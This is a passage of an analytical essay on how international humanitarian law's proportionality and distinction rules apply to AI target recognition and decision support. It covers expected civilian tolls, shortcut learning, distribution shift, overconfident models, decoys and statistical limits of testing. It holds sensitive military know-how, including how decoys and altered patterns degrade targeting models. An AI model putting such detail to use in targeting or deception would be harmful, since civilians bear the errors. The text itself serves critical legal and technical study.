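A cut-off of this kind sets who may approve a strike and does not define what is lawful. A strike expected to kill two civilians may be excessive if the target is a single parked lorry, and one expected to kill 31 may be lawful if it would stop a major attack. Policy can also be stricter than law. A 2010 directive to the international force in Afghanistan, cited by Chatham House, required commanders approving an airstrike to determine that no civilians were present, and prohibited the attack if they could not assess the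 risk.

Software already does part of this work. Vestner's chapter mentions American programs that simulate a weapon's effects many times, and one that estimates the number of non-combatants and predicts the demographic make-up of an area from the types of vehicles in it. American agencies are also developing algorithms that turn geospatial data into three-dimensional models of buildings with realistic physical properties. Machine learning can also count people in drone video or infer from phone signals how many people sleep in a building. Each of these steps has its own error rate and relies on indirect signs, so a family without a car or a phone is hard for such programs to detect.

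Methods for estimating civilian harm often leave out secondary explosions and the later effects of losing power or water. There is no comparable method for estimating military advantage, so the commander may be weighing a casualty figure calculated to one decimal place against an impression. The harm calculation also takes the target as given, so it leaves out the chance that the target is the wrong one.

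### When the system may hit a bus instead

Suppose planners expect a strike on a rocket launcher to kill one civilian nearby. The missile's recognition software has a 95% chance of finding the launcher and a 5% chance of steering the missile to a bus carrying 20 civilians, all of whom would die. The expected toll is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95.

That is almost twice the figure on the planners' form, and more than half of it comes from an event that will probably not happen.

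It is unclear whether the deaths on the bus belong in the proportionality assessment. The main argument for leaving them out is that they are not "incidental" harm. According to Chatham House, harm is incidental only if it occurs in the course of an attack directed against a military objective, and other rules cover attacks directed against civilians. On this view, if the missile homes in on the bus, it attacks the bus. The 5% chance therefore raises questions of distinction and precautions, and the proportionality assessment concerns only the civilian near the launcher.

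The argument for including them is that the commander decides only to fire at a launcher, and the bus is a foreseeable and unwanted result of that decision, much like a house hit by a stray bomb. This is more persuasive for an autonomous weapon than for decision support, because the user of an autonomous weapon chooses only a type of target. With decision support, an officer who looks at the bus on a screen, mistakes it for a launcher and approves the strike has chosen that particular vehicle.

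The meaning of "incidental" does not settle the matter, and Sari notes in a separate article that lawyers have paid little attention to the term. One approach he describes treats harm as incidental only if it is a side consequence of the attack and not its main effect. Whether the deaths on the bus meet that test depends on what counts as "the attack". They are the main effect of the missile's flight, but a side consequence of the commander's decision to adopt a policy of firing at launchers.

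Schmitt and Schauss deal with misidentification before proportionality, when they ask whether the target may be attacked. They compare the value of the desired effect, reduced by the chance of failing to achieve it, with the harm that a misidentification would cause, multiplied by its probability. For the bus, the expected harm is one death (0.05 × 20). Their formula for this stage requires the expected advantage to be greater than the expected harm, whereas proportionality rules out an attack only if the harm is excessive. As written, their scheme is therefore stricter about the bus than about the civilian beside the launcher, but it still allows a considerable risk of misidentification if the target is valuable enough.

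In their proportionality assessment, they also reduce the anticipated advantage by the chance of misidentification, so the launcher counts for at most 95% of its value even if they leave the bus deaths out of the harm.

The classification matters most for a commander who has already done everything feasible to verify the target. If the bus is relevant only to verification and precautions, and the comparison that Schmitt and Schauss propose is not part of the law, no rule limits the remaining risk. If the bus belongs under proportionality, the whole expected toll of 1.95 must not be excessive relative to the military advantage. The ICRC explains in a report on an expert meeting about proportionality that incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. If a second scan of the vehicle would halve the chance of hitting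 the bus, it would reduce the expected toll from 1.95 to about 1.48. Under either classification, the commander must carry out the scan if it is feasible, even if 1.95 would not have been excessive.

### The average, the likely outcome and the worst case

Adding up probabilities in this way assumes that "expected" harm in law means average harm, which is open to doubt. Suppose an attacker can destroy a headquarters by shelling or by an air strike. Shelling will certainly kill two civilians. The air strike has a 1% chance of setting off a suspected ammunition store beside a crowded shelter and killing 200 civilians; otherwise it will kill nobody. The average toll is two in both cases (0.01 × 200 = 2 for the air strike). The table shows how many deaths the attacker would have to consider under different readings of "expected".

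| Reading of "expected" | Shelling: two certain deaths | Air strike: 1% chance of 200 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all outcomes | 2 | 2 |
| Only harm that is more likely than not | 2 | 0 |
| All foreseeable harm, counted in full | 2 | 200 |

Each reading has some support. Schmitt and Schauss multiply the value of each possible harm by its probability and add the results to get the average. They report that the experts behind the Harvard Manual took "expected" to mean probable, with a threshold of "more likely than not". The Tallinn Manual, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, records a split among its experts. A minority favoured weighting by probability, while the majority held that collateral damage is either reasonably expected and counts in full, or merely speculative and does not count. A 1% chance is close to the boundary, so on the majority's approach the air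 strike might count as 200 deaths or as none.

The drafting history is of limited help. The negotiators of the Protocol chose "expected to cause" over "create a risk of", which suggests they wanted more than a bare possibility, but their rapporteur could not explain the difference. Under the British manual, an attack on a fuel depot is unlawful if it creates a "foreseeable risk" of excessive loss.

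The choice between these readings matters more for a system that an army uses hundreds of times. If an army carries out 100 such air strikes, it should expect about 200 deaths, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. A commander who counts only likely harm would still record zero expected harm for every strike. This is a strong reason to reject the "more likely than not" reading for rare and severe errors.

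The proportionality rule applies to each attack separately, which makes it difficult to assess the combined harm of many strikes. In *Kupreškić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that a series of doubtful attacks might become unlawful through its cumulative effect. Chatham House finds little support for this and treats repeated heavy harm as a sign that the attacker may not be taking precautions. Strikes count together when the military advantage of one depends on the others, as with linked anti-aircraft sites. The attacker must then assess civilian harm and military advantage across the same strikes, so a commander who relies on the advantage of the whole operation must also include the small risk of disaster in every strike.

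Weighting harm by its likelihood seems the most defensible reading, since it neither ignores a 1% chance of 200 deaths nor treats it as a certainty. The air strike and the shelling may still differ legally, even though both average two deaths. Chatham House lists severity as a factor separate from likelihood, so a commander may reasonably give the chance of killing 200 people more weight than two certain deaths. To make that judgement, the commander needs the system to report the range of outcomes as well as the average.

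### A judgement made at activation

A forecast of civilian harm goes out of date as people move. Article 57(2)(b) therefore requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the expected harm would be excessive. Chatham House adds that belligerents must do what is feasible to monitor the battlefield and update their assessments. For example, if earlier strikes have damaged a town's water-treatment works, any further damage weighs more heavily. But the user of an autonomous weapon may have to make the forecast hours before the strike.

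Suppose a weapon circles over a district for six hours and strikes a rocket launcher if one appears. A market is open for two of those hours. A strike would kill one civilian while the market is closed and 25 while it is open, and the launcher is equally likely to appear at any time. The average toll of a strike is therefore (4 × 1 + 2 × 25) / 6 = 9 deaths. If destroying the launcher would justify ten deaths but not 25, the average is acceptable when the commander activates the weapon. But in a third of cases the launcher would appear while the market is open, and the weapon would carry out an attack that a person watching the market would have had to call off.

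The average can mislead a commander even if every figure behind it is correct, because it combines situations that the law would treat differently if someone observed them at the time. If the user must assess every possible strike at activation, as the ICRC holds, this activation would be unlawful. Sari's alternative, in which the weapon carries out part of the verification, would have to be extended here so that the weapon detects the crowd as well as the launcher. The simplest remedy is to limit the hours and area of operation so that the market is closed whenever the weapon is active.

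The forecast of military advantage also becomes outdated. The launcher may have fired all its rockets, or the opposing army may have retreated beyond its range. A person who learns of this can reconsider, but the duty to suspend an attack depends on something becoming "apparent", and nothing becomes apparent to a commander who has no link to the weapon. In 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and five other states proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons that would require commanders to consider both the presence of civilians in the area during the period of operation and the weapon's performance. This covers what commanders can foresee when they activate the weapon, but does not by itself give them a way to update the forecast afterwards.

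### Better forecasts or displaced judgement

The case for software is strongest in forecasting. A program can compare many combinations of weapon, angle and hour in the time a planner needs for one, and may find an option that destroys the target with fewer deaths. It can also account for small probabilities that people under pressure tend to neglect. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, concentrates on the dangers of AI decision support but accepts that such tools can improve situational awareness and sometimes help protect civilians. She cites a 2022 study by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski on using AI to reduce civilian harm.

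Vestner predicts that AI will change how armed forces apply the law. Software needs explicit parameters, so armies that use it for proportionality assessments will probably have to express "excessive" in numbers, a process Vestner calls objectivisation. Tomasz Zurek and colleagues have already built a working model that assigns numerical weights to civilian life, injury and property, and to components of military advantage such as ground gained and the safety of the attacker's own forces. The model then factors in probabilities and compares the two sides. One advantage is that other people can inspect the weights, which they can't do with a commander's private sense of what a target is worth.

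Someone must still make the value judgement of how many lives a kilometre of ground is worth, and the model shifts that judgement from the commander who knows the situation to a person who set the weights months earlier. Chatham House holds that no mechanical formula can determine whether civilian harm is excessive, and that the commander must decide this reasonably and in good faith. The American manual likewise expresses doubt that the comparison suits quantitative analysis.

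Some legal scholars object to programs that would recommend whether an attack is proportionate. A learned model assesses a new case by its resemblance to cases in its training data, while the law requires an assessment of each attack in its own circumstances. Suitable training data is also scarce. Courts have rarely ruled on proportionality, and Chatham House notes that some of the relevant trial judgments concerned attacks with no military objective, while others were at least partly overturned on appeal. A developer would probably have to train the model on an army's own past decisions, and the model would then reproduce that army's mistakes.

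These objections are much weaker against a program that only estimates how many people are in a building. Commanders used damage tables and casualty cut-offs long before machine learning, and rejecting a better count would leave them with a worse one. Dorsey replies in effect that the older tools were already part of the problem. She sees the cut-off as one example of turning legal and ethical judgements into numerical thresholds, a habit that AI extends through its speed and scale. A commander who sees an estimate of three deaths and a cut-off of five may check whether three is accurate and never ask whether the target justifies any deaths. If the software also produces 50 such cases a day, the commander has little time to consider that question.

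The danger is credible, but legal argument cannot establish how large it is. A useful test would give officers the same cases with and without a numerical estimate and compare their forecasts and reasons. In the meantime, software can forecast the expected deaths, with the range and the main gaps in the data, and leave the value judgements to the commander, who decides what the target is worth and whether the harm is excessive. This division works only if the commander has the time and authority to reject a strike even when the expected deaths fall below the cut-off.

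### A duty to reduce uncertainty

The proportionality rule judges commanders by what they could foresee, which might seem to reward ignorance. Chapa, who writes about the ethics of war rather than the treaty rule, argues that armed forces have a duty to improve what their commanders can foresee. In his example, a commander has two plans. The evidence suggests that plan A will kill ten civilians and plan B 100, so the commander chooses A. Through no fault of the commander, the evidence is wrong, and A kills 100 civilians when B would have killed ten. The commander acted permissibly on the evidence, but better evidence would have saved 90 lives. Chapa places the duty on armed forces because they could have acted years earlier, whereas the commander can do little at the moment of decision.

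Chapa's main precedent is bombing accuracy. Air forces measure it by the radius of the circle within which half the bombs fall. For American bombers that radius was about 1,200 feet in the Second World War, and training alone reduced it to about 1,000. Laser guidance reduced it to about 25 feet during the war in Southeast Asia. He argues that proportionality applied throughout, and that commanders had to judge each attack by how their weapons performed in practice. Even a small radius leaves uncertainty about how far away the other half of the bombs will land.

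Because deep learning adds a further layer of uncertainty, Chapa proposes that armed forces improve the systems, particularly by making them easier to explain, and teach commanders how they work. He argues that a commander can use a laser-guided missile without understanding optics, but needs some knowledge of a neural network's inner workings to recognise the conditions in which it will fail.

This is a moral argument, but the law contains something close to it. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that an attack would not break the proportionality rule, and Chatham House holds them to the information they have or could reasonably be expected to have. An army that could easily have measured how often its software mistakes buses for launchers, and chose not to, would struggle to argue that the deaths on the bus were unforeseeable. The proposal about education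 is weaker by itself, because a commander who understands neural networks in general still does not know whether the chance of hitting the bus is 5% or 0.5%. Training may prompt the commander to ask for that figure, but someone must already have measured it under conditions similar to those of the attack.

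## How learned target recognition fails

Recognition software can mistake a bus for a launcher, and how often it does so depends on where an army uses it as well as how its developers built it. In training, the model learns to use any pattern that separates launchers from other vehicles in the developers' images, including differences in background, season or sensor angle. A model that relies on such a pattern can score very well in tests and then fail in a nearby area where the pattern doesn't hold.

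### What the model learns from its images

Suppose an army trains a model on photographs of launchers taken during a snowy winter exercise and photographs of civilian trucks taken in summer. The model can learn to label any vehicle in snow a launcher. If it does, it will still score close to 100% on test pictures set aside from the same collection, because snow separates the two groups there too. In use, it will flag civilian trucks as launchers in winter and miss launchers in summer.

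Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut, because it gives the right answers in the data without any lasting connection to the object. One way to detect a shortcut is to hide the object and measure how accurate the system remains. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) applied this test to synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which produces images of the ground by day or night and in any weather. For more than 25 years, the main benchmark for SAR recognition systems has been MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. A modern network identified the right type 99.1% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and retrained and retested the network. It still identified the right type 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

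Radar specialists had warned about this since 2004. A newer benchmark, ATRNet-STAR, was meant to be harder, with 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. With the vehicle hidden, the network still scored 63.3% on it, compared with 2.5% for guessing. With only the vehicle visible, scores were also high on both benchmarks (98.5% and 87.3%). A model can therefore score well using either the vehicle or its surroundings, and the overall score does not show which one it uses.

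### A new scene or a new angle

A shortcut causes errors under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from its training and test data. ATRNet-STAR includes a version of the test in which developers train on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and test on a factory, a town and woodland. Shaya's network scored 96.8% on new images from the familiar scenes and 22.8% on the unfamiliar ones. Hiding the background in both training and testing raised the score on unfamiliar scenes to 30.8%, so background shortcuts explain some of the loss but not most of it.

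False alarms can rise sharply when a detector is used on images from a dataset it was not trained on. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compares drone detectors that use thermal images. On one dataset, 3% of detections were false when the detector had trained on images from that dataset, and 76% were false when it had trained on other images.

The earlier precision calculations assumed that a system's 95% detection rate and 2% false-flag rate hold outside the trials. If unfamiliar surroundings changed these rates to 60% and 20%, the share of correct flags would fall from 98% to 75% at the remote site with ten launchers and ten civilian vehicles, and from 32% to about 3% in the district with ten launchers among 1,000 vehicles.

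The best-known military example involves the angle of the sensor. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, included in Air and Space Forces Magazine's news digest of 13 December 2021, reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official. The Air Force first had an experimental recognition program search for one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor at an oblique angle. It then had the program search for several missiles in data from another sensor, almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90%.

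The 90% is the program's confidence, and the article gives no accuracy for the first sensor, so the figures do not show that accuracy fell from 90% to 25%. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, the test cannot establish how much of the failure came from the angle.

Shaya's experiments isolate the angle. They keep the amount of training data fixed and vary only how steeply the radar looks down.

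| Gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83–89% |
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

The first row is for networks trained on images from a single angle. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, though Shaya did not test whether much more data at every angle would help.

A gap in the data for some vehicle types can be worse than the same gap for all of them. Shaya withheld images of ten of the 40 types at the test angle and kept images of the other 30. When the nearest images of the missing types were 45° away, the network identified those types correctly only 9% of the time, compared with 22% when it had no images of any type at the test angle. It labelled almost 90% of the missing types' images as one of the 30 types included at that angle. It identified those 30 types correctly 69% of the time,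 so a user could think it fairly competent. A targeting system might similarly label a local make of bus as a military vehicle if that make is missing from its data. How often this would happen is unknown, because all 40 types in the benchmark are civilian.

Defense One points out that collecting more images to improve target recognition is harder for armed forces, which need pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles, than for makers of self-driving cars, who can photograph pedestrians from every side. Simulated images can fill some gaps, but simulators simplify the physics. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that models trained on simulated radar images do not generalise well to real measurements.

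### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Chance also affects what a model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 networks on the same photographs with the same method, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details such as the starting values. The networks performed almost identically on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would be about 11 points apart.

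D'Amour and colleagues use the term "underspecification" for cases where the data and training method allow many different solutions that do equally well on the test. A network's score on the standard test did not predict its score on the pixelated images, so developers could not have used the standard test to pick the best network for pixelated images. Any two networks disagreed on about 16% of the standard images, but on 51% of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

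These networks are old, and a larger model in the same study did better, averaging 55.5% on the pixelated images. Its standard deviation on those images was 0.8 points, still about eight times its standard deviation on the standard test.

Two targeting models from the same supplier, trained on the same data and with the same score, may make different mistakes in the field. A crew that has learned from experience when to distrust one model cannot assume that its replacement will fail in the same situations. The same problem affects the legal review of updates.

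### Confidence that stays high

In the Air Force test, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 65 percentage points. If models became less confident as they became less accurate, unfamiliar data would be less dangerous, because more scores would fall below the threshold and the system would flag fewer objects. Sari proposes that a weapon hold fire below a set level of confidence, to respect the presumption of civilian status. This safeguard depends on confidence falling with accuracy.

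Engineers measure calibration by sorting a model's answers into bands of similar confidence and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers. Suppose a model gives 80 answers at 90% confidence, of which 60 are right (75%), and 20 answers at 60% confidence, of which 12 are right (60%). The gaps are 15 points and zero. Weighting each gap by its band's share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 = 12 points.

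Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on four sets of satellite and aerial pictures. On clean images, the models averaged 84% accuracy, with a calibration error of about four points. When the researchers added a medium level of simulated cloud, accuracy fell to 34% and almost every model was overconfident. At the heaviest level, cloud covered the whole picture and accuracy unsurprisingly fell to 15%. The more serious failure was that the models still gave confident answers when little was visible, with calibration errors of 32 to 82 points. Motion blur did less damage, with accuracy still averaging 66% at the medium level.

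Two standard corrections, rescaling the confidence figures and averaging several models, did not solve the problem. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. A buyer could not have avoided the problem by choosing the model with the best calibration in clear weather, because the models' ranking in clear weather barely predicted their ranking under cloud.

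A threshold chosen on familiar images may therefore give little protection in unfamiliar conditions. An analyst who sees "launcher, 0.90" cannot tell from that score whether the conditions are familiar or unfamiliar. Information from outside the model, such as the weather or the sensor's angle, is more useful. Shaya suggests that a system calculate how far the current angle is from that of the nearest reference image of each possible vehicle, and refer the case to an analyst if the gap is large.

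### Decoys, camouflage and altered patterns

An enemy can adapt to the software, unlike natural obstacles such as clouds. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I expressly allows camouflage and decoys as ruses of war, so an attacker has to expect them. Decoys add false targets, and camouflage makes the system miss more real ones. Altered patterns on an object can have either effect by causing the software to misclassify it.

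In the district with ten launchers, the system flags 9.5 launchers and 19.8 civilian vehicles on average. If the enemy sets up 30 decoys and the system flags 90% of them, the list grows by 27 entries and the share of correct flags falls from 32% to 17%. An attacker who hits a decoy in an empty field loses only the missile, but a strike on a decoy beside houses may kill civilians without bringing the advantage the commander expected.

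Camouflage can endanger civilians indirectly. An army that finds its system is failing to detect launchers may lower the threshold for flagging a vehicle, which also puts more civilian trucks on the target list. If fighters disguise launchers as ordinary trucks, the army may also retrain its model on the disguised launchers, which makes the model more likely to flag real trucks.

Even changes that nobody designed to deceive can greatly reduce accuracy. Shaya cites an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy on MSTAR, a benchmark where networks usually score about 99%, fell to 50–60% when the ground around the vehicles in the test images was replaced. The vehicles themselves were unchanged. An opponent who can try many changes and keep the most effective should be able to reduce accuracy further.

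Decoys fool human observers too, but an army may run the same model on every drone, so a deception that works against one will probably work against all of them until the army changes the model. Tests on undisguised objects therefore probably understate the error rate against an enemy who tries to deceive the model.

### How far larger models have narrowed the gap

Developers increasingly adapt large models already trained on huge collections of images to a particular task. In 2020, this brought limited gains. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that even training on 1,000 times more data came nowhere near closing the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar photographs.

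More recent models handle some kinds of poor image much better. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested models for satellite and aerial images against 12 kinds of damage, including haze, blur and noise. In classifying scenes, such as airports or beaches, models trained to match images to text lost about 4 to 8 percentage points of accuracy on average, while those trained to fill in hidden parts of images lost 12 to 29. Larger versions of two of the models lost about five points, and smaller versions about eight. The strongest model's accuracy fell only from 97.4% to 91.8% on average, though motion blur reduced it to 71%.

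The improvement is less clear for tasks closer to targeting. Models trained with text lost about as much performance as the others when they had to find individual objects. The larger versions lost more than the smaller ones when the models had to label every part of an image.

Models still struggle with new places and sensors. In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner compared eight large satellite-image models on 11 tasks in which the location, date, scale, sensor or data source changed. The models did about 20% worse on the changed data, whatever their size. General-purpose models and ordinary models trained for a single task showed a similar drop. *GeoCrossBench* reports that the best specialised models do no better than a general-purpose one when the satellite changes. Shaya tested a model already trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background slightly more than the network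 trained on photographs did, and scored only 16.8% in unfamiliar scenes.

The most direct military evidence comes from *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026). The group, from European research institutes and defence firms, tested publicly available detectors on unpublished images, so no developer could have trained on them. The images show people, cars, tanks and artillery in France and in snowy Norway. The group scored the detectors by average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, and 100% is perfect. Bigger models did better, but the best reached only 29.3%. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised the best score on images taken from the air from 18.7% to 27.1%, but the best score on images taken from the ground fell from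 29.7% to 21.9%.

These scores partly understate the detectors' usefulness, because a detection counted only if its outline closely matched the labelled one, and some detectors found a tank but left out its barrel. But the test was easier than real targeting in one important way. It put civilian and military vehicles in a single class, so a detector could get a perfect score without telling a bus from a tank. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Armed forces that have such images may well have better models than these, but they face the same problem whenever their own data come from other places and seasons.

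### Language models

Different kinds of software fail in different ways, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn against applying criticism of one kind to another. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. A language model writes text, and suppliers offer such models to armed forces to draft reports, summarise intelligence and answer questions about it. Vision-language models let a user describe in words what to look for in an image.

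Some detectors search for whatever objects the user names, and the wording of the request affects their results. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested such detectors on aerial images with 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories. When the request listed all 80 categories, Grounding DINO found 218 objects, and 11% of its detections were right. When the request listed only the categories present in each image, about three on average, it found 2,650 objects, and 70% of its detections were right. When "Aerial view of" was added to the category names, 93% of its detections were right, but it found only 2.3% of the objects.

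Analysts usually do not know in advance what an image contains, so they can rarely use the shorter list. Two analysts looking for the same thing may also phrase the request differently and receive different lists of targets. A test of such a system therefore covers the model only with a particular wording, and an army that lets its analysts write their own requests is using combinations of model and wording that nobody has tested.

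Language models can also invent a meeting, a name or a date that appears in none of the intelligence, an error that a classifier labelling trucks cannot make. Airwars warns that language models used to translate and classify social media posts can fabricate material and miss the nuances of dialect, though it gives no rates. The invented detail reads as fluently as the rest of the report, and often comes without any score that might prompt a check. An analyst who cannot read the original language may have no practical way to find it.

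Plausible mistakes are harder to catch than absurd ones. After the US Air Force tested AI tools that draft attack plans, a general told reporters that the tools' errors had been subtle (Breaking Defense, 2025). In his example, quoted in TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a plan assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without allowing for cloud. Any planning software could make this mistake, but a reviewer needs to know both the weapon and the weather forecast to notice it.

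Finally, a language model can give different answers to the same request, because it usually chooses each next piece of text with some randomness. It may translate a message as "launching soon" in one run and "setting off soon" in the next. If it labels a message a threat in 70% of runs, two runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Operators can reduce the randomness, but the system may then just repeat one of the two answers. Running the request several times is more informative, since disagreement reveals a doubtful case. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every run comes from the same model and may repeat the same mistake.

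### Why a weapon's scatter is easier to foresee

Shells and bombs also miss, but their errors have a shape that a commander can use. In the simplest model, impacts form a bell-shaped cloud around the aim point. If half of them land within a distance *R*, the chance that one lands farther away than *r* is

0.5^((*r*/*R*)²).

With an *R* of 10 metres, about 6% of the bombs land more than 20 metres from the aim point and 0.2% more than 30 metres. A commander can therefore reduce the risk to a nearby house by choosing an aim point farther from it. Range and wind change the pattern, but armed forces have measured these effects and can allow for them. The model leaves out failures such as a broken fin or a jammed guidance signal, which can send a bomb much farther off target.

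Recognition errors are not related to distance in this way. A bus that the software mistakes for a launcher may be ten kilometres from the nearest real one, and an accurate missile makes the result worse because it hits the bus. Distance from the training data would be a more useful measure. Shaya's results for radar angles come close to providing one, because accuracy falls fairly steadily as the angle moves further from those in the training data. But nobody can measure the difference between sandstone and a town in degrees, and several such differences usually occur together.

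### Errors that fall on one group or place

The law treats clustered errors differently from the same number of errors scattered at random. Suppose a system flags 1,000 vehicles during a campaign, and 980 are launchers. If the 20 errors are spread evenly, every flag has a 98% chance of being right. Now suppose all 20 occur in one valley, where farmers carry irrigation pipes on their trucks, and the system flags only 25 vehicles there. Then only 20% of the flags in the valley are right, while all the flags elsewhere are correct.

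Distinction applies to each attack, so the 98% average cannot justify a strike in the valley, where a flag does not meet even Norway's more-likely-than-not standard. The commander could also exclude the valley as a precaution, which would give up five launchers but avoid all 20 errors. That precaution is hard to reject as unfeasible, and it would not be available if the errors were evenly spread.

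Until someone finds the pattern, however, the commander has a figure that is accurate for the campaign as a whole but badly wrong for the valley. After several strikes on pipe trucks, the pattern is arguably part of the information on which a commander is judged under the *Galić* standard, even if no one has looked for it.

Errors with a common cause also weaken the usual safeguards. If a system wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles, and a second scan has the same error rate but fails independently, both scans will wrongly flag the same vehicle only 0.04% of the time. But if a truck's cargo of pipes confuses the software on both scans, the rate stays near 2% and the second scan gives false assurance. A convoy of ten trucks carrying pipes would probably produce ten flags, whereas ten independent errors would be almost impossible. Over a campaign, shared and independent errors can have the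 same average toll but very different worst outcomes, which matters for proportionality.

These patterns often follow gaps in the data. *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions* notes that images from Africa and Oceania are scarce, and a translation model may similarly have seen little of a regional dialect. People in such places may then face more errors. If the errors fall on an ethnic or religious group, they also raise the question of adverse distinction, which Rule 88 of the ICRC's study of customary law prohibits in applying IHL on grounds such as race, language or religion. It is unclear whether an unintended difference in error rates breaches that rule, but an army that knows of the difference and does not correct it has a weaker defence.

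## What a test can establish

Testers estimate a system's error rate from a sample of cases, so the measured rate will usually differ somewhat from the true one. Standard formulas give the likely size of that difference if the cases are independent of one another and resemble those the system will process in use. Images from a few test ranges are often not independent, and war makes it very hard to ensure that test cases resemble those in use.

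### From a count of errors to a bound

Suppose a system examines 300 civilian vehicles in a trial and wrongly flags none of them. Its true false-flag rate may still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and any higher rate would make the clean result less likely still. Testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. For *n* independent trials without a failure, the bound *p* solves

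(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% describes the method, since testers who always use it will set the bound too low in at most about one test in 20.

If the system wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 civilian vehicles in a test, the measured false-positive rate is 2%, and the true rate lies roughly between 1.2% and 3.1%. In the district with ten launchers among 1,000 vehicles, where a 2% rate gave a precision of 32%, precision could therefore be anywhere from about 24% to 44%, even if the district resembles the test perfectly. At the remote site with ten launchers and ten civilian vehicles, precision stays between 97% and 99%.

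The textbook formula for a confidence interval works badly when a rate is close to 0 or 100%. After a test with no errors, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the system were known to be perfect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compares this formula with better methods. For a classifier that finds 88% of 30 known positive cases, the textbook formula gives an interval of 76.3% to 99.6%, while the more accurate Wilson formula gives 71.9% to 95.5%. Only positive cases count toward the detection rate, so a trial with thousands of trucks and 30 launchers measures how often the system wrongly flags trucks more precisely than how often it detects launchers.

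The same problem affects rare kinds of civilian vehicle. If only 15 of the 1,000 vehicles were ambulances and the system misread none of them, the error rate for ambulances could still be as high as 18%. Drug regulators face this problem with side effects, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, applies the rule of three separately to age and sex groups. To show that fewer than 1% of ambulances are misread, testers need about 300 ambulances. A random sample with the same share of ambulances would need 20,000 vehicles, so seeking out ambulances and reporting their error rate separately is more practical.

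Comparing two systems takes more data than bounding the error rate of one. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that testers need about 3,700 trials of each system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% failure rate. If an army tests two suppliers' systems only a few hundred times each, any difference it sees between them may be due to chance.

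### Images from the same scene

The formulas above treat every image as new evidence. But 50 images of one car park share the same light, ground and sensor angle, so a system that errs on one of them is likely to err on others. Statisticians describe this with a within-scene correlation, ρ. It is 0 if errors in a scene are unrelated and 1 if the system gets all the images in a scene right or all of them wrong. If each scene supplies *m* images, then *n* images carry about as much information as

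*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. For 1,000 images from 20 scenes, with a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, and the effective sample size is about 64. A clean result then supports a bound of roughly 5% instead of 0.3%. Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the usual formulas is only an approximation, and recommends statistical models that represent the clustering directly. A clean test also contains no errors from which to estimate the correlation, so testers must take it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

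More images of the same scenes barely increase the effective sample size. Ten thousand images of the 20 scenes would be equivalent to about 66 independent images, and the figure could not exceed 67 (20 / 0.3) however many images were added. If testers instead spread the original 1,000 images over 200 scenes, the effective sample size would rise to about 455.

Real correlations can be much higher than 0.3. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark that questions language models about industrial maintenance, averages about 45 questions per underlying rule. The correlation within a rule averaged about 0.9 across 30 models, so the whole benchmark provides only as much information as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widened the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. With each rule counted as one observation, none of the four closest comparisons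 between top models was statistically significant. A targeting test that uses many video frames from each flight may well have the same weakness, which its total frame count would hide.

### One model across a fleet

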